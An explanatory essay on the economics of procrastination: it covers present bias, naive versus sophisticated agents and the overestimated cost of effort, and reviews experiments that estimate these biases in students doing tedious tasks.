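# Procrastination and the overestimated cost of effort in models of incentives

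## What is procrastination, and how does a small bias cause a long delay?

Procrastination is putting off a task for longer than one had planned, to one's own detriment. A student who means to begin an essay on Monday but begins it on Thursday night is procrastinating, and so is an employee who has intended since spring to claim back his travel expenses. Psychologists have studied procrastination mainly among students, and *Read This Paper Later* (Fischer, 1999) cites an estimate that 95% of them do it. Economists treat it as a question about incentives, asking why people work less than they intended and what anyone who depends on the work can do about it.

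Economic models of this problem have an agent, who chooses how much effort to make, and a principal, who sets the pay, deadline, contract or test and cares about the result. The principal may be an employer, a teacher, a firm or a certifier. Working is unpleasant, or at least keeps the agent from something more pleasant, and economists write this disutility as an effort cost c(e) for effort e. The marginal cost is the disutility of a little more work. A sensible agent stops when the marginal cost exceeds the benefit of a little more work to him, but the principal would often like him to continue. The effort gap is the difference between the effort the principal prefers and the effort the agent chooses.

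Some of that gap involves no mistake, since the agent bears the whole cost of his effort and gets only part of the benefit. But he may also have present bias, which means he gives the cost too much weight because it comes now and the reward comes later. Or he may have a cost misbelief, which means he is wrong about how bad the work will be. Most economic models of procrastination start from present bias.

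### Discounting and present bias

People like to have pleasant things soon and unpleasant things late. The standard model of this is exponential discounting, in which the agent multiplies tomorrow's utility by a factor δ slightly below 1, the next day's by δ², and so on. These preferences are time-consistent, meaning that the agent trades off day 100 against day 101 at the same rate whether he thinks about it today or on day 100. An exponential discounter can be lazy, but a plan that looks best to him now will still look best when the day comes, unless he learns something new in between.

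Exponential discounting also leaves almost no room for impatience from one day to the next. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) considers someone who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounts exponentially, his weight on utility a year away is 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026, so he cares nearly forty times as much about now as about next year, and nobody is that impatient. Even a difference of 0.1% a day gives a yearly factor of 0.69, which looks reasonable for the coming year but would also have to apply between the seventh and eighth years from now. If people are noticeably impatient over a single day, something other than δ must be causing it.

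The usual remedy is one more parameter. From the standpoint of day t, the agent values his present and future utilities as

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

where uₜ is the utility he experiences on day t and β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1 this is exponential discounting again. With β = 0.8, everything later than now loses a fifth of its weight, tomorrow and next year alike, and δ then does its slow work on top.

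Robert Strotz analysed preferences that change as time passes in 1956. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the two-parameter β-δ form in 1968, in a paper about altruism between generations, and David Laibson's 1994 dissertation turned it into a model of self-control within one person. Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, lists several names for the idea, including "hyperbolic discounting" and "quasi-hyperbolic discounting". Strictly, the hyperbolic form is the one psychologists used, which weights a delay of x by 1/(1 + kx). O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that economists preferred the β-δ form largely because it is easier to work with, and that little evidence compares the two directly. But they have come to think that the β-δ form is closer to the psychology, because nearly all of the departure from consistency concerns the present moment.

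O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), illustrate a preference reversal with a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant activity on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Suppose each hour causes one unit of disutility, β is 0.8 and δ is 1. On 1 February, both dates are in the future, so β reduces the weight of seven hours to 5.6 and of eight hours to 6.4, and the agent chooses 1 April. When 1 April arrives, the seven hours are immediate and count in full, as 7, while the eight hours still count as 6.4. He therefore postpones the work and has to do an extra hour. With these hours, the reversal occurs for any β below 7/8. It occurs even though he has learned nothing new about the work and his preferences follow the same formula in February and April.

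In practice, people also change their minds mostly in this direction. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* illustrate this with remarks people don't make, such as "I plan to exercise less next year." If people broke their plans at random, some would plan to be idle and then end up working.

### Akerlof's box

George Akerlof gave procrastination its first serious treatment of this kind in a 1991 lecture, using an example from his own life. While he was spending a year in India, his friend and fellow economist Joseph Stiglitz visited and left a box of clothes for Akerlof to send on, because of luggage limits. Akerlof expected sending it to take a full day's work. Every morning for over eight months, he decided to do it the next morning. He finally put the box in with a shipment another friend was sending home.

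The lecture turns the story into a small model, which the blog post *Akerlof on Procrastination* (2025) quotes. Posting the box costs c, the value of a day's work. Stiglitz's use of the clothes is worth x a day, with no discounting. On day T, at the end of the year, the box can travel free. Each morning, that day's other business seemed pressing to Akerlof, while his business several days off was vague, so he overvalued the cost of posting the box today relative to any future day. Every day he put it off to the next, until day T − c/x. From then on, the remaining days of use were worth less than a day's work, so it was sensible to wait for the free shipment. If c is 10, x is 1 and T is 365, this happens on day 355. Posting the box at the start would have been worth 365 − 10 = 355 to the two friends together.

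Akerlof (1991), in *Procrastination and Obedience*, was interested in how small mistakes add up to a large loss. Each morning's choice was nearly the best available and lost only a day's use of some shirts. He attributed the mistakes to salience, meaning that present costs are more vivid than future ones. On this view, the agent's true preferences are his long-run ones, and the extra weight on today is a kind of illusion. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that the preferences in Akerlof's model are essentially β-δ preferences, though he framed them differently.

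Salience alone would not have kept the box in India for eight months. As Fischer observes, Akerlof's agent must also be wrong about what he will do later. If he had realised on the first morning that he would want to postpone again every morning after that, he would have seen that posting the box "tomorrow" was not an option, and he would have posted it at once.

### What the agent believes about tomorrow

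Two agents with the same β can behave very differently if they hold different beliefs about their future bias. A naive agent doesn't expect to be present-biased in the future, and believes that from tomorrow on he will act as he now wants himself to. A sophisticated agent knows exactly how biased he will be and predicts his behaviour correctly. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) added the partially naive agent, who knows that he will be biased but underestimates by how much. They write an agent's belief about his future β as β̂. The naive agent has β̂ = 1, the sophisticated agent has β̂ = β, and the partially naive agent has β < β̂ < 1.

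Suppose a task has an effort cost of 10, and the agent loses another 1 in future benefits every day he leaves it undone. Let β be 0.8, for illustration, and let δ be 1.

On any morning, doing the task costs the full 10 because the work is immediate. Waiting until tomorrow costs 11, which is 10 for the work and 1 for the lost day, but because all of that lies in the future, it feels like 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. So the naive agent waits, expecting to work tomorrow. The next morning he compares 10 with 8.8 again, because yesterday's loss of 1 is gone whatever he does. The comparison is the same every day, so he will keep waiting until something else stops him. After thirty days he has lost 30, three times the cost of the task, although no single decision lost him more than 1.

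The sophisticated agent works out when he would actually do the task if he put it off. A wait of one day feels like 8.8, two days like 9.6 and three days like 10.4, so he will wait two days but would rather work now than wait three. Suppose he must do the task by day 30. On days 28 and 29 he would leave it to day 30. On day 27, leaving it would mean a wait of three days, so he would work. Counting back, he would also work on days 24, 21, 18 and so on down to day 3. If he receives the task on day 1, he does it on day 3. With a final date of day 31 he would do it on day 1, and with day 29 on day 2. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that the same possibilities remain with no final date, so an agent who will tolerate two days of delay acts on the first, second or third day.

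How costly must delay be before the naive agent stops? If a day's delay costs x, he works today once the effort cost c is no greater than β(c + x). Rearranged, this is

x ≥ c(1 − β)/β

which here comes to 10 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.5 a day. Below that he waits forever, and at or above it he does the task on the first morning, so a penalty that lifted the daily cost of delay from 1 to 2.5 would cure him. O'Donoghue and Rabin derive the same rule with δ included, putting βδ in place of β. The total benefit of the finished task appears nowhere in it. As long as the task is worth doing at all, what decides between today and tomorrow is the effort cost and the price of one day.

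Partial naivety is nearly as dangerous in this example. The agent with β = 0.8 will tolerate a two-day delay. Suppose he believes that his future β is 0.84. An agent with β = 0.84 would tolerate only one day, since two days feel like 0.84 × 12 = 10.08. So he expects that if he waits today, he will do the task within two days. He can tolerate that delay, so he waits, and he reasons the same way every morning after. An error of 0.04 about his own β is enough to make him delay forever, as a wholly naive agent would. If he instead believes his future β is 0.82, he correctly predicts that his future self would tolerate two days, and he does the task after a short wait at most. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that in any given situation, an agent who is close enough to sophisticated does not procrastinate, but that for any degree of naivety, however slight, there is some task the agent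 delays forever.

### How much a small bias can cost

If β is 0.99, rather than the example's bias of a fifth, and each day's delay costs 0.1, the naive agent still never starts, because the daily cost is below his threshold of 10 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.101. After a hundred days he has lost 10, as much as the task would have cost him. The sophisticated agent with the same β tolerates only one day of delay and loses 0.1.

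O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version. They measure losses by the agent's long-run preferences, that is, with β set to 1, and assume that no reward or cost can exceed some amount X. When a task's cost is immediate and its reward delayed, the sophisticated agent's worst possible loss approaches zero as β approaches 1. The naive agent's worst loss is 2X for every β below 1, which is equivalent to giving up a task with a reward of X and no cost to do one with a cost of X and no reward. The sophisticated agent decides to delay once, knowing how long the delay will last, whereas the naive agent decides again each day and accumulates losses without ever having agreed to the total. But a slight bias makes the agent tolerate only a slight loss per day, so it takes many days to do serious harm.

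In their cinema example, the losses grow as well as add up. An agent must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the loss from missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and then 13. The reward for the report is the same whenever he writes it, and β is a half.

| Saturday | Cost of writing the report that day | Felt cost of leaving it to the next Saturday | What the naive agent does |
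|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | waits |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | waits |
| 4 | 13 | no Saturdays left | writes it |

An agent without present bias would write the report on the first Saturday and miss the mediocre film. The naive agent misses the best film. The sophisticated agent knows on the second Saturday that he would put the report off on the third, so he is choosing between a cost of 5 now and a cost of 13 in two weeks, which feels like 6.5. He therefore writes the report on the second Saturday, after a delay of one week.

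Foresight can even make a present-biased agent act too early. In another of their examples, somebody must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and his long-run preferences favor Saturday. The sophisticated agent writes it on Friday because he knows that on Saturday he would put it off until Sunday. Someone who saw only that he wrote it on Friday would be unlikely to suspect present bias.

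This applies to work, where the effort comes before the benefit. With a pleasure that does harm later, or that would be better if delayed, a small bias can badly hurt the sophisticated agent while doing little harm to the naive one. The sophisticated agent expects to give in soon anyway, so he sees little point in holding out now.

One objection to the model is that a naive agent should learn from repeated delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin partly accept this, but they doubt that people apply such lessons well. Most of us know that our projects run late, yet we still trust the schedule of the current one. This reply rests on common experience rather than measurement. In 2015, O'Donoghue and Rabin still found it hard to get clean data on the degree of naivety, though they thought that models with some naivety explained behaviour better than models without it. Endless delay occurs in a simple model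 with no deadline and no learning. The same mechanism probably operates in real life, but the delay lasts only until a deadline, a reprimand or embarrassment ends it.

### Waiting for good reasons

Delay is often sensible. Suppose the task costs 10 today but will cost 6 tomorrow because a meeting was cancelled, and a day's delay costs 1 as before. Waiting reduces the total from 10 to 7, so an agent with no bias would wait, and would have planned to do so a week ago. Laibson (2015) combines both reasons for delay in one model, in which the value of the agent's time varies from day to day and the agent is also present-biased and perhaps partially naive. In such a setting, an observer can infer very little about the agent's bias from a late finish alone.

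Fischer examined how far procrastination can be explained without present bias. Her student discounts exponentially and must put in a fixed number of hours on a term paper before a deadline, which leaves a fixed stock of leisure to use up over that time. Under the best plan, the marginal utility of leisure rises each day at the student's discount rate, so she takes more leisure early and works longer hours as the deadline approaches. The model reproduces some findings from psychology, for instance that students do easier tasks first and put off more unpleasant ones for longer, so those patterns are not evidence of present bias.

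Fischer concludes that the fully rational model needs an extremely high rate of time preference to produce serious procrastination. With logarithmic utility, the student's daily leisure shrinks in proportion to her discount factor. If her leisure halves over the four weeks before the deadline, she must be halving the weight of future utility every four weeks, so utility a year away has a weight of roughly one eight-thousandth. Fischer also concedes that the model cannot explain why students regard their procrastination as a problem. The student in the model is carrying out her plan, including the all-nighter, so she would have no reason to complain.

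The best way to tell the cases apart is therefore to compare what the agent does with what he planned. Some economists define their terms by this comparison. *Procrastination and Impatience* records a usage in which "procrastination" is unplanned postponement caused by incorrect beliefs, and "delay" is postponement the agent planned while correctly foreseeing his own behaviour. By that usage, the sophisticated agent's two-day wait is a delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper uses "procrastination" more broadly, for any waiting that the agent's long-run preferences would rule out. The difference doesn't matter for Akerlof's box. Waiting a year for a free shipment might have been a defensible plan, given the effort of posting anything, but it was not his plan on any of those mornings.

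### When more choice makes it worse

So far the agent has had one task and has chosen only when to do it. Usually he can also choose how ambitious to be. He can revise a report quickly or thoroughly, or take the first savings plan on the list or research them to find the best one. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that this freedom can turn a prompt person into a procrastinator, because he uses different criteria to choose the task and to decide when to start. He picks the task with the greatest long-run net benefit. He then decides whether to start today by the rule above, weighing the effort it takes against what he would lose by a short delay.

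In one of their numerical examples, a completely naive agent has β = 0.6 and δ = 0.8 per period. An easy task takes no effort and brings a benefit of 22 in every later period. If it is the only task available, he does it immediately. Suppose he could instead do a harder task, which takes 40 units of effort and brings a benefit of 40 in every later period, but he can do only one of the two. Doing the easy task now is worth 52.8 to him, doing the hard task now is worth 56, and doing the hard task next period is worth 57.6, so he plans to do the hard task next period. He faces the same three values every period, so he keeps postponing and ends up with nothing, even though the effortless task is available the whole time.

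In standard theory, adding an option that a person never takes cannot change his choice among the others. Here it does, because he believes he is about to take it. A sophisticated agent is not affected, because he never expects to do a task that he won't do. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any agent who is even slightly naive, there is some task that would stop him from doing anything if it were added to his options. In one of their examples, an employee would join the company pension plan at once if it offered a single investment, but when it offers several, he keeps planning to work out which is best and doesn't join.

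Higher stakes do not reliably help either. If the benefits of the two tasks in the example are half as large, 11 and 20, the agent prefers the easy task and does it immediately. At the original 22 and 40, he prefers the hard task but keeps postponing it. At 44 and 80, he loses so much by waiting each period that he does the hard task immediately. Important goals call for more effort, which is more tempting to postpone, but a large enough loss from delay can outweigh that temptation.

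Multiplying all the benefits can shift the agent's plans towards the more laborious task, as it did here. Adding the same fixed amount to every task's benefit instead leaves the ranking of the tasks unchanged and increases the loss from each period of delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a large enough increase of this kind always gets the agent to act.

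## When is procrastination the same as overestimating the cost of effort?

Suppose an agent sits down to work and must decide how much to do. The cost comes now and the reward comes later. Write B(e) for the benefit he will eventually get from effort e, and leave out δ, which hardly matters over a few days or weeks. He chooses e to maximise

βB(e) − c(e)

Dividing this by β doesn't change which effort is best, so he makes the same choice as someone who maximises

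B(e) − c(e)/β

This second person has no present bias. He gives the reward its full weight but believes the work is 1/β times as unpleasant as it is. With β = 0.83, he overestimates the cost of effort by about 20%. An observer who sees only how much work each person does cannot tell the two apart.

The factor 1/β also appears in models of delay. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, call it b and describe present bias as scaling up whatever happens now by a factor of b. In that notation, the naive agent's threshold for delay is (b − 1)c.

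We could equally apply β to the reward and say that the agent underestimates the benefit of working by 17%. Bönisch, König and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked students in a large university course how much they expected to gain from studying. The average answer rose by about 20% before the exam and fell by about as much afterwards. The researchers think that students exaggerate the returns to study to make themselves work. If so, a student's stated belief about the benefit may itself result from present bias.

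### What the bias costs in one choice

Suppose the benefit of effort is B(e) = e and its cost is c(e) = e²/2. Each unit of effort then brings a benefit of 1, and the marginal cost is e, which rises as the agent tires. An unbiased agent works until the marginal cost reaches 1, so he chooses e = 1 and gets a surplus (benefit minus cost) of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, in which people chose how much tedious transcription to do, estimates β at 0.83. An agent with that β stops at e = 0.83, and his surplus is 0.83 − 0.83²/2, or about 0.486. He does 17% less work than the unbiased agent but loses only 2.9% of the surplus.

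The loss is small because he leaves out the work least worth doing. At e = 0.83, a little more effort would add 1 in benefit and 0.83 in cost per unit, a net gain of 0.17. This gain falls to zero as e approaches 1. In this example, the share of surplus lost is exactly (1 − β)², so a bias of 1% loses him 0.01% of the surplus.

The principal loses more than the agent. Suppose an employer gains another 0.5 from each unit of effort, on top of what the agent gains. The employer's gain falls from 0.5 to 0.415, the full 17%, because the last unit of effort is worth as much to the employer as the first.

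Repeated delay is worse for the agent too. When he puts off a whole task, he can't cut only its least valuable part. The daily loss he will accept shrinks roughly in proportion to the bias rather than to its square, and a naive agent accepts it again every day. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that repeated delay can also mislead researchers. If monthly data record the result of thirty slightly biased daily decisions, a model with one decision a month will make the agent look extremely impatient.

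The equivalence also has limits when the agent can delay, because it concerns how much he does now. A constant overestimate of the cost leads him to do too little work, but not to procrastinate. In the earlier example, the task costs 10, each day's delay adds a loss of 1, and β = 0.8. Someone with no present bias who believes that the task costs 12.5 on any day compares 12.5 for doing it today with 13.5 for doing it tomorrow, so he does it today or decides that it isn't worth doing at all. To procrastinate, he would have to believe each day that the task costs 12.5 today but will cost only 10 tomorrow.

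### Why finishing late proves little

Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that an observer who can't see people's costs can't identify present bias from when they finish. In one of their examples, an agent has thirty days to pay a parking fine, the hassle of paying varies at random from day to day, and not paying at all costs him 5. They compare an agent who has no bias with a sophisticated agent who has β = 0.8 and a somewhat different distribution of hassle. On any given day, the chance that an agent who hasn't yet paid will pay differs between the two by less than half a percentage point. If they still haven't paid by the last day, both have about a 73% chance of paying then.

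Their general result is stronger. For any β and δ, and any record in which the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, some unchanging distribution of costs and benefits will produce exactly that record, whether the agent is sophisticated or wholly naive. Economists often get round this by assuming a particular shape for the distribution, but that assumption then largely determines the estimate. In another example, the agent has no bias, and the analyst knows the true mean and variance of the agent's payoffs but guesses the wrong shape. The analyst estimates a β of about 0.82 when assuming a normal distribution and about 0.56 when assuming an extreme value distribution, another common choice.

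### Five ways to tell the biases apart

Separating present bias from an overestimated cost requires changing something that affects only one of them. The table shows such changes for the example above. One agent has β = 0.83 and knows the true cost. The other has no present bias but always believes the cost is c(e)/0.83.

| Situation | Present bias | Overestimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| He chooses his effort on the day, and the reward comes later | 0.83 | 0.83 |
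| He chooses his effort well in advance | 1 | 0.83 |
| He enjoys the reward while he works | 1 | 0.83 |
| He learns the true cost before choosing on the day | 0.83 | 1 |
| He wants to bind himself in advance | Yes, if he knows about his bias | No |
| Lowest later payment for which he signs in advance to supply an effort of 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Present bias drops out of choices made in advance because β then multiplies the cost as well as the benefit. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that estimating it requires some choices between now and later and others between two later dates. In their example, how hard a job seeker searches today depends heavily on β, while the lowest wage he would accept depends mainly on his long-term discounting. If he plans too little effort even for a date months away, β can't be the reason.

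Immediate rewards remove the effect of β in the same way, but cash paid the same day may not be an immediate reward. O'Donoghue and Rabin stress that present bias applies to when a person experiences utility, not when he receives money. A worker with savings can buy a good dinner tonight whether his employer pays him today or next week. The test works better if the reward is something he enjoys during the work itself, or if he has no other money to spend.

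Accurate information about the cost should change the behavior of an agent who overestimates it, but not of one who is present-biased. But present bias can itself cause a mistake about the cost. In *Misinterpreting Yourself*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025) model an agent who remembers what he did but not why, and who stubbornly believes that his β is higher than it is. He exercises less than he expected to, concludes that exercise must be more unpleasant than he thought, and then exercises even less.

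For example, suppose an agent has a β of 0.8 but believes it is 0.9, and a unit of exercise brings a future benefit of 10. In judging how unpleasant today's exercise will be, he gives equal weight to his belief about the average and to how he feels today. In the long run he overestimates the average disutility of a unit by 2, and he exercises as little as a well-informed agent with a β of 0.7. Telling him the true disutility would raise his exercise only to the level of a well-informed agent with a β of 0.8. So if people work more after learning the true cost of effort, they were mistaken about it, but present bias may have caused the mistake. This agent also comes to predict his own behaviour perfectly, so a researcher who checks only his predictions will mistake him for a sophisticated agent.

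A wish to bind oneself in advance is the classic sign of present bias, but an agent who refuses to pay for commitment may still be present-biased. The agent who overestimates the cost of effort expects to do exactly what he now thinks best, so he sees nothing to gain from restricting himself. A naive present-biased agent sees nothing to gain either, and even a sophisticated one may gain very little. In the example, binding himself to an effort of 1 would save the sophisticated agent 2.9% of his surplus, so he would refuse to pay a modest fee for it.

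Not every apparent commitment comes from present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe people who keep buying snacks in small packets although large ones are cheaper. These people may be trying to limit how much they eat, or they may predict each time that they won't want many. Similarly, people may buy assets that are hard to sell because those assets pay more, rather than to restrain themselves. In other theories, people change their minds but have no wish for commitment. Agents in Gabaix and Laibson's (2017) model reverse their choices because they foresee the future imperfectly, and they have no self-control problem. Ericson and Laibson (2018) proposed the broader term "present-focused preferences" for models that favour the present, and noted that these need not involve inconsistency over time or a taste for commitment.

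The two agents still differ in which contracts they will sign. Any contract has to meet the participation constraint, which means that when the agent signs, he must expect to do at least as well as by refusing. An effort of 1 really costs 0.5. If the present-biased agent signs well before the work starts, his bias doesn't distort the comparison, and he accepts a payment of 0.5. The agent who overestimates the cost thinks the work will cost him 0.6 and demands that much. If they sign on the day they work and are paid later, both demand 0.6. A principal can therefore pay present-biased workers less by recruiting them early, but this doesn't work with people who overestimate the cost of effort.

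Contracts don't distinguish present bias from every other mistaken belief, though. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models borrowers whose preferences are consistent over time but who may overestimate how patient they are likely to become. In a limiting case, the model corresponds to the fully naive agent of the present-bias literature.

### Too costly or not costly enough?

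Researchers describe procrastinators in ways that seem to contradict each other. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) describes them as overweighting present costs. In *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020), an agent with β below 1 underestimates future costs. *The value of information on deadlines* (Serena, 2018) models a procrastinator who, in the first period, underestimates the cost of working in the second, and then finds the work harder than she expected.

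Overweighting the present is equivalent to underweighting the future, because an agent's choice depends only on the ratio of the two weights. If he counts a cost of 10 as 10 today but as 8.3 tomorrow, we can say either that he marks tomorrow's cost down by 17% or that he marks today's up by 20%.

Serena instead describes the agent's forecast. Suppose he plans on Monday to do a task on Friday, and he knows it will cause him 10 units of disutility. On Monday he gives those 10 units the same weight as the later benefits. On Friday he will weigh them as if they were 10/0.83, or about 12. If he is naive, he doesn't foresee this extra weight, so on Monday he underestimates how reluctant he will be on Friday, even though he correctly predicts how unpleasant the task will be. Serena simplifies this by having the agent underestimate the cost of effort itself, which leads to the same abandoned plans.

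A sophisticated agent does not make this forecasting error, but he may still postpone work for a while. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) explains that he knows tomorrow's work will feel b times as costly when he does it. But he minimises the cost as he sees it today, and today he counts tomorrow's work at its true cost.

The procrastinator overestimates the cost of effort when he acts, if we measure by the weight he gives the same cost in his long-range plans. A naive procrastinator also underestimates it when he plans, if we measure by the weight he will give it on the day. A cost misbelief is different from both, because we measure it against the disutility he later experiences.

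People can also have a real misbelief that biases them in the same direction as the naive planner's error. They may think next week will be quieter than it turns out to be. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker explain such planning errors without present bias. In their model, optimism makes the future more pleasant to look forward to, and people trade this off against the better decisions that accurate beliefs would bring. Such an optimist plans a lot of work, finds himself busy and puts it off, as a naive present-biased agent would.

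Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, tried to separate the two in an experiment with 209 undergraduates. On Monday morning in each of two weeks, the students divided ten dull computer tasks between that evening and Wednesday evening. On Monday evening they divided them again, and chance decided which division counted. The morning's division had a one in five chance of counting, which a student could raise to four in five by agreeing to do extra tasks. Before the second week's choices, the researchers reminded a random half of the students whether they had moved tasks the week before, and how their actual bedtimes compared with their planned ones.

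A present-biased student who learns about his own bias finds tonight's work as unattractive as before, so he should put off just as much, but he may become keener to commit himself. An optimist who learns about his optimism should make a more realistic plan and then change it less. The researchers found signs of both. Without the reminder, each task a student had put off in the first week was associated with about a third of a task put off in the second. With the reminder, that link disappeared. The reminder also raised the number of extra tasks students would accept in exchange for commitment, by about 0.44 for each task they had put off.

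Breig and colleagues then classified the reminded students who had changed their division of tasks in the first week. They attributed the behaviour of 25% to present bias, 39% to mistaken beliefs and 21% to both, while 15% fitted neither. These shares are rough because only about three in ten students had moved any tasks, leaving around thirty to classify, and the researchers compared each with a single similar student who got no reminder. The evidence that present bias can't be the whole explanation is firmer, because it comes from the full sample.

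The reminder seems to have worked largely by changing students' plans. When students who had put off tasks in the first week were reminded of it, they assigned themselves less work for Monday evening, though the estimate is imprecise. Their plans became more accurate, but an employer who wanted more work done on Monday would have gained little.

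## Do people choose less work when it starts at once?

Breig and colleagues' experiment was too small to estimate β well. A good estimate requires each person to make many choices between working now and working later. For a long time, researchers used an easier method and asked people to choose between money now and money later.

### The trouble with money

In a typical experiment, people said how much money today was as good as $50 in a month, and how much money in a month was as good as $50 in two months. An exponential discounter gives the same answer to both questions. Somebody who answers $40 to the first and $45 to the second is more impatient when one of the dates is today, and economists took that as evidence of present bias.

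In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013, published in a journal in 2015) give several reasons to distrust such answers. A participant who prefers money today to money next month may only doubt that the experimenter will keep the promise to pay. When several teams made the later payments as reliable and convenient as the immediate ones, most of the inconsistency disappeared. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, also found that at least half of his participants were time-consistent when they chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later.

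A participant can also borrow and save. Suppose he can have $48 today or $50 in a month, and he can borrow at 1% a month. However impatient he is, he should take the $50, borrow $49.50 against it and spend that today. His choice then depends on the interest rate, not on β. Tedious work largely avoids this problem, because he can't borrow or save an hour of typing, and the researcher knows when the unpleasantness occurs. But as Augenblick and colleagues concede, he might still offset the work by skipping his laundry on the day of the experiment.

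### Greek letters and Tetris

The study ran for seven weeks with 102 students at Berkeley, who did two dull computer jobs, copying blurred Greek letters and playing Tetris. One task was a row of Greek letters or four completed rows of Tetris, and took a little under a minute. In week 1, each student divided tasks between a day in week 2 and the same weekday in week 3. When the day in week 2 arrived, the student divided them again without seeing the earlier answers. A lottery then picked one of these divisions, which the student had to carry out. Anyone who completed everything received $100 in week 7, so the choices affected when students worked but not what they earned.

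Each week, before making any decisions, the students also had to do ten tasks from each job. They therefore couldn't avoid logging on by leaving all the work to one day, and they were about equally tired each time they made decisions.

Each task a student took on for the earlier day, in week 2, spared him between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3, depending on the exchange rate. Across these rates, the 80 students with usable data each assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier day when they chose a week ahead, and 24.1, about 9% fewer, when they chose on the day itself.

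To get from this drop to β, we need to know how fast the marginal cost rises. If the fortieth task is hardly worse than the tenth, even a slight bias will shift a lot of work, but if it is much worse, a strong bias may shift only a little. The exchange rates help here, because a student whose marginal cost rises slowly will move a lot of work to whichever day is cheaper. Augenblick and colleagues assume that doing e tasks on top of the compulsory ten costs (e + 10) to the power γ. At an exchange rate of one for one, and with δ = 1, the division a student likes best on the day satisfies

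(e₂ + 10)/(e₃ + 10) = β^(1/(γ − 1))

where e₂ and e₃ are the tasks for weeks 2 and 3. They estimate γ at 1.59 and β at 0.89. A student with these values who had planned 25 tasks for each week would do between 21 and 22 on the first day and leave the rest. The two jobs gave similar results, with a β of 0.90 for Greek and 0.88 for Tetris.

The students also divided $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, and received any money they chose for today in cash on the spot. Their β for money was 0.97 over all the choices and 0.99 over those with a three-week delay. A student's β for effort was almost unrelated to their β for money. If the same person can be impatient about work and patient about cash, an employer can learn little from how staff handle a bonus about how they will handle a tedious report.

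In week 4, before a second round of the same choices, the students could decide whether the division they made in advance would count with a probability of 90% or 10%. With no money at stake, 59% chose 90% and so largely bound themselves. These students had been more biased in the first round, with an estimated β of 0.84, compared with 0.97 for the others. This link is some evidence that the bias is real and that people partly know about it.

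Few students would pay even 25 cents to commit, though. When commitment cost that much, 91% preferred to stay flexible, and when staying flexible cost that much, 90% preferred to commit. Augenblick and colleagues are reluctant to conclude much from these prices, because their method may not have suited such small differences. The students who chose commitment also had little to gain from it, since in the first round they had cut their work on the day by between three and four tasks, or about three minutes.

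### Do people see it coming?

The β of 0.83 used earlier comes from *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, by Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many unpleasant transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on a later date. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which fits the β-δ form.

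The participants also predicted how much work they would choose when the day came. Someone who knew their own present bias would predict a low number, but most participants did not predict one. Augenblick and Rabin conclude that participants understood no more than 24% of their present bias. The abstract on Rabin's website gives a range of 9–18%, based on estimates for individuals.

An agent with a β of 0.83 who recognises 24% of the 0.17 by which it falls short of 1 would believe that his future β is about 0.96. He would still be naive enough never to start the earlier task, which costs 10 plus 1 for each day's delay. Waiting a day feels like a cost of 9.13, which is less than the 10 for acting now. He expects to act tomorrow because, with a β of 0.96, a further day's wait would feel like 10.56.

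Augenblick and Rabin also varied whether participants chose before or after doing some tasks. Those who had just finished tasks wanted to do 4–12% fewer. Tiredness today is no reason to want less work next week, though it may be a good reason to want less work immediately, because tired people find tasks harder. Augenblick and Rabin interpret the result as projection bias, in which people judge future work by how they feel now. This effect can be as large as that of present bias. An experimenter who asked about today's work when people were tired, and about next week's when they were fresh, could find a β well below 1 in people who had no present bias.

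### Three days in a row

In Augenblick and Rabin's experiment, the pay always came later than the work. A participant's prediction of what he would do next week therefore depended on how he expected to treat money as well as effort, because he would be weighing immediate work against later pay. To estimate how self-aware people were, Augenblick and Rabin had to assume that the same β and β̂ applied to both money and effort. Fedyk (2024) used the same approach and assumption. This assumption may well be wrong, given how differently the Berkeley students treated money and effort.

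Cerrone and colleagues (2026) recruited 138 people for an online experiment in which they retyped strings of characters on three consecutive days, and 115 finished. On each day, participants chose how many jobs to do that day and on the remaining days, at wages from 1p to 9p a job. The first job was one string, the second was two, and so on, so 13 jobs required retyping 91 strings and earned at most £1.17. Everyone received all their pay on the evening of day 3.

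This timetable allows two separate comparisons. On any given day, the difference between the amount of work a participant chooses for that day and the amount he chooses for later reflects his β for effort. His pay is due on day 3, so if he were impatient for money, he would agree to more same-day work on day 3 than on day 2.

The participants assigned about four more strings, or 14%, to later days than to the current one. The timing of pay changed their choices by only about 1%, which could easily be chance. Cerrone and colleagues estimate β at 0.70–0.79 for effort and 0.93–1.09 for money, depending on the model's details. Roughly as many participants were impatient for money as showed the opposite pattern, so these differences largely cancel out in the average.

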